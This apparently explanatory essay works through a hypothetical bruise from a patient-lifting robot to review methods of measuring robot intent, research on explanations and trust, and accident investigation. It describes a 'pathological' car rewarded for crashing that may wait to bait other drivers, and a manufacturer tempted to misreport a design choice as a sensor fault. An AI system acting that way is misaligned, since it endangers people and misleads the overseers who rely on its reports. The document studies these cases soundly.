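If a patient is bruised when a robot lifts them, the family may want to know whether the harm in that particular lift was intended, and the hospital may not be able to recreate the scene. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) compares what a robot did with everything it could have done.

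Their method needs a model called a Markov decision process. The model lists the possible states of the scene, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every next state after each action. From any given moment, a program can then calculate three probabilities of the harm:

- **Pmax**, if the robot did everything it could to cause the harm.
- **Pmin**, if it did everything it could to avoid the harm.
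- **P**, if it followed its actual policy.

Two measures follow from these:

scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The scope of agency is the range of probabilities of harm that the robot's choices could produce. The intention quotient is the position of the robot's actual policy within that range, from 0 for the safest possible policy to 1 for the most harmful. A high quotient is evidence of intent only if the scope is also large, because a robot's choices reveal little about its intent when they can hardly affect the outcome.

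Suppose the harm is the patient slipping. Early in the lift, she is hanging steadily and the nurse is still some way off, and Pmin is 0.1, Pmax is 0.9 and P is 0.2. The scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.125. The robot could have made a slip very likely, but it behaved almost as safely as possible, which is evidence against intent.

A few seconds later, the sling is swinging and the patient has begun to slide. Pmin is now 0.85, Pmax 0.95 and P 0.94. The scope is only 0.1, because she would probably have slipped whatever the robot did. The quotient is high, at 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9, but with so little scope it can't show whether the robot intended harm.

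To judge a whole event, the program averages the scope over all the event's moments. It also averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments with a larger scope. Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an average scope of at least 0.5 for any verdict. If that is met, a weighted quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intent, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. For the two moments of the lift together, the weighted quotient is (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.21. This would count as evidence against intent, but the program gives no verdict because the average scope is only 0.45.

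This example shows a weakness in that the result depends on where the investigator decides the event began and ended. The robot would have been cleared on the early moment alone, but adding a moment when it was nearly powerless removed that verdict.

### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated collision. A car hits a pedestrian on a crossing after a parked truck blocks its view and a slippery stretch of road makes its brakes less effective. At each step, the car can brake, accelerate or coast. The model has about 120,000 states. The comparison excludes any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 m, since a car that hardly ever moves would be an unfair standard.

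For the collision itself, the quotient was 0.73, meaning that the car had behaved almost as dangerously as it could. But the scope was only 0.18, because the road and the truck had left the car little influence over the outcome, so the method did not determine whether the collision was intended.

The program then looked for more evidence in counterfactual scenarios. It kept the movements of the car and the pedestrian but varied the position and slipperiness of the bad stretch of road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. In effect, this tested whether the same driving would look deliberate on a dry road with a clear view. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50 over five runs of the analysis. These values were enough to count as evidence of intent. The calculation took about five minutes.

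The researchers also compared this policy with two others. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that restates the method, describes how each driver had been programmed:

| Driver | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
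| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

The program stopped gathering evidence on the second driver at its limit of 100 scenarios. More scenarios would probably not have helped, because the quotient seemed to be settling at about 0.53, between the two thresholds.

The verdicts match how the researchers designed the drivers. This is encouraging, but it was an easy test, with three drivers in one street, each with a clear character. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that a fuller validation would compare the measure with people's judgements of what different drivers intended.

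### What the quotient can get wrong

The verdicts depend heavily on the thresholds. The thesis describes these as "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand. If the upper threshold had been 0.5, the driver that ignored the pedestrian would have counted as intending to hit him. If the required scope had been 0.6, neither of the other two drivers would have received a verdict when it did.

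Cano Córdoba suggests adapting the thresholds to the standard of proof, with stricter ones for criminal trials than for civil disputes. This is sensible, but the quotient is not the probability that a robot intended harm. A score of 0.95 means only that the robot behaved nearly as harmfully as it could have.

The quotient also depends on which policies the investigator compares. Pmin was 0.1 in the early moment of the lift. If the investigator also allows a policy that puts the patient safely back on the bed at the first sign of movement in the room, Pmin might fall to 0. The quotient would then rise from 0.125 to 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, even though the robot did nothing different.

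All three probabilities come from the model of the world, so an error in the model can reverse the verdict. If the model leaves out the fact that the strap was loose, the program may find that the robot had a lot of influence when in fact the patient was going to slip anyway. The method also requires the robot's policy in a form the program can use, so somebody would first have to translate a neural network into that form.

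More fundamentally, the method ignores what the robot's software represents as true. In an example from the thesis, a car misreads "30" on speed signs as "80". It speeds up exactly where it should slow down, so it shows evidence of intentional speeding, although it is following the signs as it reads them. Cano Córdoba defends this result, arguing that for other road users, a car that systematically speeds in slow zones is equivalent to one that does so on purpose.

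That defence may satisfy a pedestrian, but not somebody who has to explain the behaviour. Suppose the lifting robot's load sensor doesn't register patients under 45 kg, so the robot brakes as hard as it would with an empty sling. Light patients would slip repeatedly, and the quotient for them could be high. "The robot was trying to hurt small patients" would be a false explanation, and it would lead the technician to look for tampering instead of a broken sensor. A high quotient is therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for concluding that the harm was intended.

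The quotient also doesn't separate negligence from bad luck. Cano Córdoba proposes that middling quotients indicate recklessness or negligence. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless driver behaves the same way wherever the pedestrian is. The proposal fits the driver that ignored the pedestrian, but careless design can produce any quotient. A robot can do its best with the sensors it has, score close to 0, and still drop a patient because nobody fitted a sensor to the straps. Its record would look the same as that of a well-designed robot that was unlucky.

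A small scope can be a sign of negligence. At the late moment in the lift, even the safest policy left an 85% chance of a slip. That doesn't count against the robot's choice at that moment, but it raises the question of why the robot had so few ways left to protect her. Perhaps its brakes were too harsh, or nobody had programmed it to lower a patient before the sling began to swing.

### Cross-examining a program

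Judson and colleagues built a tool, called soid, that lets an investigator question a decision program much as a lawyer would question a human driver after a crash. In their example, an autonomous car detects another car signalling a right turn and enters a junction without the right of way. The other car goes straight on, and the two collide.

Any of three cars could have done this. The researchers trained all three in simulation, using the same code but different rewards. The "standard" car lost a lot of reward for crashing and gained some for speed. The "impatient" car gained reward only for speed. The "pathological" car gained a lot of reward for crashing and a little for speed.

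At the moment of the crash, all three cars moved forward. Judson and colleagues point out that the standard and pathological cars could give the same explanation, that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Only their goals would differ. An explanation of one decision can therefore be accurate and still omit the most important fact, which here is what the car's goal was.

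The investigator can ask three kinds of question: what the program did (factual), whether it would have acted in a certain way in at least one case within a given range ("might"), and whether it would have acted that way in every such case ("would"). To answer, soid turns the program's code into a logical formula, and a solver either proves the answer for the whole range or returns a specific case that disproves it.

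| Car | Would it have moved whatever the other car was signalling? | Would it also have moved wherever the other car was, within a set range? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Impatient | Yes | Yes |
| Pathological | Yes | No |

The standard car responded to the signal, so it had moved because the other driver seemed to be turning off. The impatient car moved regardless of the signal. The pathological car also ignored the signal, but it waited when the other car was in certain positions. The researchers had expected it to hold back at times to bait another driver into passing in front of it. The answers took between about 4 seconds and 5 minutes.

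For the lift, an investigator could ask whether the robot would have stopped for a nurse 0.4 m away with nobody in the sling, and whether it might ever stop with nobody nearby. If the robot stops to protect bystanders, the answers should be yes and no. If it stops to make patients slip, they should be reversed. Trials with mannequins can only sample the robot's behaviour, whereas a proof covers every distance in the range, including ones a technician would not have thought to try.

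The answers from soid concern only the program's decisions. The tool has no model of the surroundings, so it can establish that the car would have moved but not whether a crash would have followed. It also assumes that the program makes no random choices, that the log is accurate, and that the code examined is the code that ran on the day. Proofs take much more computation than tests, which limits the size of the programs soid can handle. The investigator still has to think of the right questions, such as whether waiting in certain positions might be a trap, and decide what the answers mean.

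### Do robots have intentions at all?

So far, "the robot intended" has been shorthand for the result of a test. Many researchers think that nobody should use such words for machines. Ward and colleagues report that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan has warned against describing language models with terms such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". In 2023, Judson and colleagues described automated decision makers as "fancy toasters" that carry out decisions for which some person or organisation must answer. They also warn that humanising language can lead people to credit machines with morality and common sense that the machines lack, or to become so attached to machines that they overlook the harm the machines do.

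The behavioural test gives the sceptics some support. If somebody warms a room by other means, a thermostat turns off the heating, so the test, read literally, implies that the thermostat had intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that ascribing intent becomes more appropriate the better a system can be described as choosing whatever best serves its goal.

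The case for saying that a machine acts with intention starts from how people judge one another. A court cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. Judson and colleagues argue that it finds harm intentional if the facts show behaviour consistent with that purpose, and that an investigator can treat a program in the same way. Cano Córdoba and colleagues draw on a philosophical tradition that ties intention to planning. On this view, any agent with limited resources, human or machine, has to plan in order to reach a goal, and they hold that learned policies do so implicitly. Even so, they claim only "evidence of intentional behavior", partly because they cannot observe what the agent believes. The thesis recalls that the people who wrote a well-known textbook called the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell".

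An explanation of a bruise can avoid much of the dispute over whether robots have minds. A technician can test the claim that the robot would have carried on lifting if the nurse had been out of reach, and its truth doesn't depend on the robot having a mind. Saying "the robot wanted to protect the nurse" adds nothing the technician could check, and it may lead the patient to assume that the robot cares about her too. The choice of words matters more when somebody has to answer for the harm, because a finding that "the robot intended it" could draw attention away from the people who built or used the robot.

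### Whose intent, and whose carelessness?

When a robot harms somebody on purpose, a person may have intended that harm. The pathological car sought out crashes because its trainers had rewarded it for crashing. Judson and colleagues suggest that the owner of such a car might be staging collisions to defraud insurers. In such a case, the reward settings and the company's messages could be better evidence of intent than anything the car did at the junction.

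An operator can also use an ordinary robot to cause harm. Someone who knows that the lift stops abruptly when a person comes within 0.5 m could deliberately step towards it while a patient is being lifted. The decision trace would be identical to one from an accidental approach, and the robot would pass every test of its intent.

An attacker could change the minimum distance from 0.5 m to 3 m, so that the robot stops in almost every lift, or could feed the scanner a false reading. The robot could still explain each stop faithfully. The technician would therefore discover the attack only by checking the settings against the approved ones, or the reading against another sensor or a witness's account.

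Judson and colleagues assume that those who control a machine, such as its programmers, sellers or owners, are responsible for its actions, much as a business is responsible for those of its employees. They leave open whether the penalty should be greater if both the machine and its controller appear to have intended the harm. They also leave open how to treat a software fault that makes a machine behave as though it were seeking harm, when the company's records show that the company wanted to avoid harm. Under the definitions used here, harm from such a fault would be negligence if reasonable testing would have revealed the fault, and otherwise an accident, unless somebody had foreseen the harm.

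Deciding what reasonable care required is a separate task from detecting intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner provide part of what is needed with their "degree of blameworthiness". It compares the chosen action with a safer alternative:

blame = (p − p′) × (N − extra cost) / N

Here p is the probability of the harm under the chosen action, and p′ is its probability under the alternative. The extra cost is how much more money, effort or danger the alternative would have involved. Whoever makes the judgement chooses N, which must be larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the extra cost counts as an excuse. The final score is the highest score that any alternative produces.

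Suppose a dead stop makes patients slip in 20% of cases and a controlled lowering does so in 5%. If the controlled lowering costs 10 units more and N is 100, the manufacturer's degree of blame for the slip is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135.

A manufacturer can be judged by the probabilities it should have believed, even if it did not believe them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine without reading its warning about heart conditions, and a patient with a heart condition dies. The doctor thought the medicine was safe, but they judge him by the probability he would have assigned if he had read the warning. Similarly, an engineer who never opened the reports of patients slipping cannot excuse herself by saying she thought slips were rare.

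Almost any design will score above zero, and the formula doesn't set the score at which blame becomes negligence. It also works poorly for groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of fishermen who together exhaust a fish stock. Each man's restraint would have changed little, so each has a low score, although the group's score is close to 1. The bruise could be a similar case. The engineers chose the dead stop, the hospital bought a sling that fits small patients badly, and the operator started the lift in a busy room. If each contributed only a little to the risk, the formula assigns little blame to any of them, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't settle how to divide the group's blame among its members.

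## What do explanations do for patients, operators and technicians?

Patients and families assign blame for the patient's bruise based on what they saw and what somebody told them afterwards, not on a formula that gives each person a share. Psychologists have tested how explanations change people's judgements of a robot. Other researchers have asked whether an explanation helps people get a stuck robot working again.

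### Judging a robot's choice

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that had to break one norm in order to follow another. Some people will disapprove of such a robot whatever it does. Participants disapproved less, and found the robot more trustworthy, when it justified its action than when it merely explained it, even when they disagreed with its choice. They still blamed the robot for its action, but credited it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

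The lift could merely explain a stop by saying "I stopped because someone was 0.4 m away", but these results suggest that people would respond better to a justification, such as "I stopped because I must not endanger a bystander to finish a task".

An explanation might not fully restore a patient's trust in a robot that chose to take a risk. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants followed a human or robotic partner through a simulated military mission. The partner was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, it explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and its integrity (whether it kept to acceptable principles). Explaining an error repaired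 all three ratings, while explaining a choice repaired only the rating for ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

One possible reason for the different results is that the first participants judged the robot as observers, while those in the simulated mission had followed their partner into danger. The bruised patient is in a similar position to the second group. "I put the nurse's safety first" could satisfy a visitor in the corridor but leave the patient thinking that the robot does not look after her. She would be right, because none of its constraints protects her.

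The mission experiment also shows why a manufacturer might be tempted to pass off a choice as an error. Saying "the sensor misjudged the distance" might repair more trust than saying "we designed it to stop abruptly, whoever is in the sling", even if the sensor had worked perfectly. Flat denial looks like a worse tactic. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study of robots that had broken people's trust, found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation.

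People also seem to judge robots and humans differently for inaction. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports three studies in which people blamed robots more than humans for failing to act. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States. According to a series of experiments cited by Kox and colleagues, people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcomes of their decisions. If that is right, a good purpose would excuse a robot less than it would excuse a nurse. But the dilemmas in the blame studies typically set several lives against one. The lift had one person on each side of the dilemma and resulted in a bruise, so it is hard to say whether people would blame the robot more for stopping or for carrying on.

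### Wording and suspicion

The words used to describe a robot can also change how much people blame it. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with short written stories about a robot or a human whose action turned out well or badly. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, although they did not rate the bad ones as more intentional. When the researchers removed the mental terms and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed, and participants attributed more intention and praise when things went well than when they went badly. The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations when nothing in the story points to a guilty mind. Because the experiments changed both the question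 and the wording, the wording alone may not explain the reversal.

An incident report that says "the robot decided to sacrifice the patient's comfort", rather than "the controller stopped the arm at 0.4 m", invites readers to blame the robot and perhaps to overlook the engineers who chose the dead stop.

When an explanation is missing or unconvincing, people may supply a worse one themselves. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) examines "phantom costs", the hidden motives and risks that people imagine behind an offer that seems too generous. In an online experiment with 292 analysed participants, a person or a small humanoid robot offered a cookie, sometimes with $2 for eating it. The explanation was always that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated its plausibility at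 5.45 when a person gave it and 2.75 when the robot did, a very large difference (d = 1.81). The less plausible people found the explanation, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted whoever gave it, and the less willing they were to eat the cookie.

The experiment did not vary plausibility directly, so some participants may have been suspicious of everything. It also concerned a cookie, which matters far less than an injury. Still, the result is a reason to avoid explanations that only a human could truthfully give. For the lifting robot, "I was worried about the nurse" would be such an explanation, like the claim to have eaten with friends.

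### Helping an operator recover the robot

An operator standing beside a stopped lift needs to know what went wrong and what to change more than she needs a moral explanation.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which information helps people who are not robot experts. Their simulated robot had to carry objects, such as a milk carton, from a table to a kitchen counter, and failed for one of six reasons. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation with none at all. Translated to the lift, they would sound like this:

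| Explanation | Example for the lift |
|---|---|
| None | (The robot stops without a message.) |
| Failed action | "I could not finish the lift." |
| Failed action, with history | "I fastened the sling, but I could not finish the lift." |
| Failed action and context | "I could not finish the lift because someone is too close to my arm." |
| Failed action and context, with history | "I fastened the sling, but I could not finish the lift because someone is too close to my arm." |

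Each participant diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with their group's type of explanation. The analysis covered 70 online workers, after the researchers excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first round. People who were told the context improved more at naming the cause than those who got no explanation or were told only which action had failed. People who were told the history also improved more than those who got no explanation. Judging by the published test statistic, differences between the groups accounted for about 17% of the variation in improvement.

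The fullest version was most valuable for internal failures, such as a software fault, because people can't see the cause by looking at the scene. When the cause was visible, the explanations still helped people to name it, but did not have a statistically significant effect on whether they chose the right remedy. An explanation may add little when the operator can see the nurse next to the arm, but it is the operator's only information about the cause when a badly adjusted scanner has stopped the lift.

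In a second experiment, with 41 people, a neural network trained only on data from the kitchen wrote explanations for failures in an office. Participants identified causes as well with its explanations as with handwritten ones, and much better than with none. They also identified remedies better with its explanations than with none, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

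Ten trained versions of the network wrote the correct explanation about 82% of the time on average, and the researchers used the best one with participants. The network had trouble telling whether an object was too far away or too close to other objects. Someone who believed the wrong explanation would move the object closer instead of clearing space around it. Das and colleagues measured answers about simulated failures, so it remains to be shown that operators would recover a real robot faster.

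In a later study, *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) used a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies that guides people to the right drawer with speech and lights. A hidden person controlled the cart and made it fail on purpose. It left out the drawer number, paused for three seconds, pointed to the wrong drawer or announced that it had not understood. The 41 participants were 12 nurses and medical residents and 29 lay people in a university laboratory.

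The robot's failures left people confused, annoyed, frustrated and feeling less in control. When asked how it should have recovered, they strongly preferred that it speak rather than signal with lights alone. Over repeated failures, confusion fell and frustration rose. By the third abrupt stop in a shift, the lift's operator may already know why it happens, and hearing the same sentence again will not help her. Batra and colleagues recorded feelings and preferences, but did not test whether a spoken explanation helped people get the right medicine out of the drawer sooner.

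### How much to say under time pressure

It seems obvious that a robot should say less when people are in a hurry. The evidence is less clear. Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, asked 60 engineering students to steer a robot by remote control through a simulated clinic with three patients. When the robot met an obstacle, it stopped and told the student how to drive around it. Half of the students had 70 seconds for each obstacle and the others had no limit. Everyone tried three levels of detail:

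| Level | What the robot told the student |
|---|---|
| High | Eight single movements, each announced once the previous one was complete |
| Medium | The same route in four combined steps, also one at a time |
| Low | The whole route in one sentence before starting |

With the time limit, the high and medium levels of detail worked about equally well, and both beat the low level on every measure. The level of detail had a very large effect on wrong movements (r = 0.91), a substantial effect on trust (0.56) and a small effect on completion time (0.11). Without the limit, the high level also led to fewer collisions and wrong movements than the medium level. Among the hurried students, 43% preferred the high level and 40% the medium one, although the researchers had expected the medium level to do best under time pressure.

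The medium and low levels both gave brief directions. They differed mainly in timing, since the low level gave all the directions at once and left the student to remember them. So for an operator with a patient hanging in a sling, pacing the message may matter more than shortening it. The robot could first ask the operator to check the patient, then ask the nurse to step back, and only then tell the operator how to lower the sling.

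The messages that Kumar and colleagues call explanations were driving instructions, though, so their results don't establish how many reasons a hurried operator can absorb. The students steering around a box were also under much less strain than a nurse whose patient is slipping.

### What a technician's diagnosis needs

An operator only needs to know what to do next, but a technician has to find whatever would make the same thing happen again. Das and colleagues point out that traditional fault diagnosis is aimed at experts and describes faults in terms of components and internal data. One example is "localization mismatch with odometry", which means that two of the robot's estimates of where it is disagree. Most operators couldn't use that phrase, but a technician would know from it where to start.

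"Someone was too close" gives her very little, because several different faults could lie behind the same message:

- The nurse was really 0.4 m away, and the robot worked as designed.
- The scanner measured a curtain.
- The scanner was out of adjustment and read short.
- Someone had changed the minimum distance.

To diagnose a problem, a technician has to rule out other possible causes, which requires the raw reading, the sensor it came from, the settings in force and the exact time. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* (2026) describes a similar need after an adverse event, when people reviewing a surgical AI system will ask on what basis it produced its output, from which source and when.

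A technician also needs to know what the robot did not measure and which checks nobody has done yet. This information would unsettle a patient, but it tells the technician what to inspect by hand. She also needs to compare the lift with others, because one hard stop with a loose strap suggests a different repair from twenty hard stops in which every lightweight patient slid.

The experiments on trust and recovery recruited students, online participants and medical staff, not service technicians, so we have to infer technicians' needs from their task.

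### When an explanation wins too much trust

An explanation can raise trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it. A patient may agree to another lift, or an operator may stop watching the sling, because the robot sounds competent. Yet most of the research on blame and trust counts an increase in trust as a success.

Surgeons can accept bad advice even when it comes without an explanation. In an experiment that Morais, Godbole and colleagues published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026, 19 surgeons looked at 20 still images from robotic gallbladder operations, with marks suggesting where to cut. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), they accepted 60.6% of the incorrect suggestions (43 of 71) and 76.9% of the correct ones, so they were only moderately more likely to accept good advice than bad. The suggestions were mock-ups, not the output of a real AI system, and the surgeons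 couldn't move the camera or probe the tissue as they could in an operation.

The experiment tested suggestions without explanations, so it doesn't show whether surgeons would have done better or worse if each mark had come with a reason. The acceptance rate also doesn't show how many surgeons would have made the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this for doctors. Those who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave a matching one in 29 of 51 cases (57%), and those who had not seen it still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, and much of what looked like obedience to the AI was error that doctors also made without it.

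*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a stronger result from an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Adding reasons can make this worse for lay people. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a study in which non-experts and primary care providers diagnosed skin diseases with several kinds of AI explanation. The non-experts became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted explanations written by a language model whether these were right or wrong, and found them more convincing when they were vague or generic. "I stopped for safety reasons" is that sort of explanation, because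 it would fit any stop and the patient could never tell if it was false.

Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians in that study, and it did not often mislead the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against better evidence, occurred in its purest form in only about 7% of cases. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. The bias was weak or absent where experts did a task from their own work. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to hurry.

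However, expertise doesn't reliably protect people from accepting bad explanations. In a study reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, cardiac surgeons rated how five language models reasoned about complex cases. After seeing experts' reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.6% in the other direction. The study concluded that the main problem was surgeons accepting plausible but wrong reasoning. Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't reliably show whether they will accept its errors either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly from nursing, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

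Trust can also return without any explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet $2 of their pay on either its next attempt or a fair coin. If the robot succeeded straight after a failure, they were as willing to bet on it as if it had never failed. Trusting a robot again after one success is reasonable when it is picking up objects, but it would be a mistake with the lift, because a smooth lift in an empty room is no evidence about the next sudden stop.

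On balance, the objection is strongest for the patient, who can't check the scanner and may hear only one account. It applies less to an operator who can look around the room, and least to a technician with the raw data and the time to test it. This is a reason to make the patient's explanation specific and to include facts that could lower her trust. A good experiment would have a working robot and a faulty one give explanations in the same style, and test whether people learn to trust the working one more.

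### Who should tell the patient?

There is very little evidence from patients themselves. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* explored patients' opinions but did not test explanations. The patients commonly saw such robots as more "objective" than surgeons and expected them to cause less harm. This favourable view may be a risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes.

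None of the experiments above tested an explanation on someone a robot had just hurt, or on a care home resident. Researchers could study these groups without injuring anyone by interviewing people after real incidents, or by asking volunteers to sit in a sling that stops gently and safely. In *Communicating Complex Decisions in Robot-Assisted Therapy*, Bettosi, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe that research on therapy robots rarely considers how a robot should communicate its decisions. They want a human therapist always available to step in, and note that healthcare staff often act as the link between the patient and the machine.

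Who should speak is therefore decided more by argument than by data. A clinician can examine the patient's arm, notice that she is frightened or confused, and answer unexpected questions. The lifting robot may not have detected the injury. An apology from it would also be odd, since it can't make amends or promise to change its own design. According to a 2026 viewpoint published by the American College of Surgeons, inadequate or imprecise explanations of a new technology can quickly destroy trust after a bad outcome, and patients must understand who is accountable if something goes wrong. If only the robot explains what happened, the patient could get the impression that nobody is accountable.

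But a clinician can get the robot's reasons wrong, and may have an interest in blaming the machine or protecting a colleague. She should base her explanation on the decision trace, not on her own guess about what happened.

Explanations can be timed to what people know and what the patient can take in. While she is hanging in the sling, the robot need only say that it has stopped and call for help. Once she is safe and someone has examined her, a clinician should tell her what is known so far, without waiting for the technician. If the technician later finds that the scanner had detected a curtain, the clinician has to go back to her and correct the first account. Hospitals may also have a legal duty to inform the patient, sometimes by a set deadline.

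### Three accounts of one incident

Suppose that the record of the lift, again invented, contains these facts:

- At 10:42, the robot was moving a 62 kg patient from bed to chair.
- Its front scanner measured a person 0.4 m from the arm. The minimum was 0.5 m, and no other constraint was active.
- The controller ordered a full stop, and the arm came to rest in 0.2 seconds.
- The planner had generated no option to lower the patient first.
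- The settings contained no constraint to protect the person in the sling, and no sensor monitored her position or the straps.
- A staff note, added at 10:50, says that she slipped as the lift stopped and bruised her arm.

The robot speaks to the operator immediately, before anyone writes the staff note: "Please check the patient. I can't detect whether she has slipped. I raised her from the bed, then stopped because my scanner measured someone 0.4 m from my arm. I need 0.5 m." When the scanner shows the space is clear, the robot adds, "You can lower her now with the hand control." This account includes the context and history that helped people in the kitchen experiment, and the robot gives the last instruction only when the operator can use it.

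The doctor examines the patient and then tells her, "You slipped and bruised your arm when the lift stopped suddenly. It stopped because it detected someone close to its arm. It has a rule for protecting people nearby, but none for protecting the person in the sling, so this could happen again. We'll move you another way until we've had the lift checked. I'm sorry that you were hurt." The doctor says "it detected someone" because nobody has tested the scanner yet. She avoids saying "the nurse came too close" because that would make a design problem sound like the nurse's fault.

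The technician receives a written account: "The front scanner reported a person at 0.4 m (limit 0.5 m) at 10:42. Only the distance constraint was active. The robot came to a full stop in 0.2 s with a 62 kg load. The planner generated no lowering option. There is no data on the straps or the patient's position, and the slip is known only from the staff note. Remaining checks are the scanner adjustment, the strap condition, and whether a slower stop would have held the patient within the distance available."

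The patient gets an apology but isn't told about the 0.2 seconds, which the technician's copy includes without the apology. If the patient's daughter later reads the technician's copy, she should find more detail but nothing that contradicts what the doctor told her mother.

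## What have investigators learned from robots' records?

The operator, the patient and the technician could all get consistent accounts of the lift because its invented record was complete and correct. Investigators of real accidents can't count on having such a record, so they have to find out what the robot recorded, whether it is right and what is missing.

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, borrow their method from industries such as aviation, where investigators ask what happened, why it happened, and what would keep it from happening again. The purpose is to learn, so investigators usually work separately from anyone assigning blame or liability, which lets staff speak openly. Many investigators use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which safety depends on several layers of defence, such as alarms, training and regulation. Every layer has holes, and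 an accident happens when the holes line up. Investigators therefore look for weaknesses in all the layers, using recorded data, documents and interviews.

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no such process for robots that work among people. They imagined a grandmother who collapses at home while her care robot wanders around the room instead of calling for help. To find out why it didn't call, her family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

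### A staged accident in a warehouse

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. The two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved, and carried out a genuine investigation.

In the story, Paul stacks heavy containers while wearing a powered exoskeleton, a suit whose motors add force to his arms. His co-worker Mike scans the labels and supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the suit's extra strength to push him on purpose. Paul denies pushing him and says Mike was goading him and trying to throw him off balance.

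Mike goes home. Paul ignores advice to take a break and starts lifting again without waiting for another supervisor. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. The paramedic can't move Paul's injured arm because the suit has gone stiff. Paul later says the suit stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. His manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

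The suit had an ethical black box, a robot's equivalent of a flight data recorder, which stored 12 values once a second. Six were readings of muscle activity in the upper arms and the resulting commands to the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, an unplanned fault kept the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data.

The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But without the muscle data, the investigators could not be confident of this, and they never established whether Mike was pushed or tripped.

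They had much more success with the second accident. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, and they concluded that the suit had lost power while he was lifting a box. They were right about the power, which the organisers had planned to disconnect.

The zeros alone were weaker evidence than this success suggests, because a failed recorder can also produce a row of zeros. The investigators and organisers realised this afterwards and recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. In this case, other evidence helped to rule out a recorder fault. Paul and the paramedic had both described the suit as stiff, which a recorder fault alone would not have caused. A power loss explained the stiffness better than the manager's theory about Paul's mood.

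The investigators also found the log hard to read, and wanted a tool that could plot the values or replay the movements. They wished they had studied the log before the interviews so they could have asked more precise questions. But they saw a risk in starting with it, because data can be persuasive even when it is incomplete.

### Why the log could not prove a deliberate push

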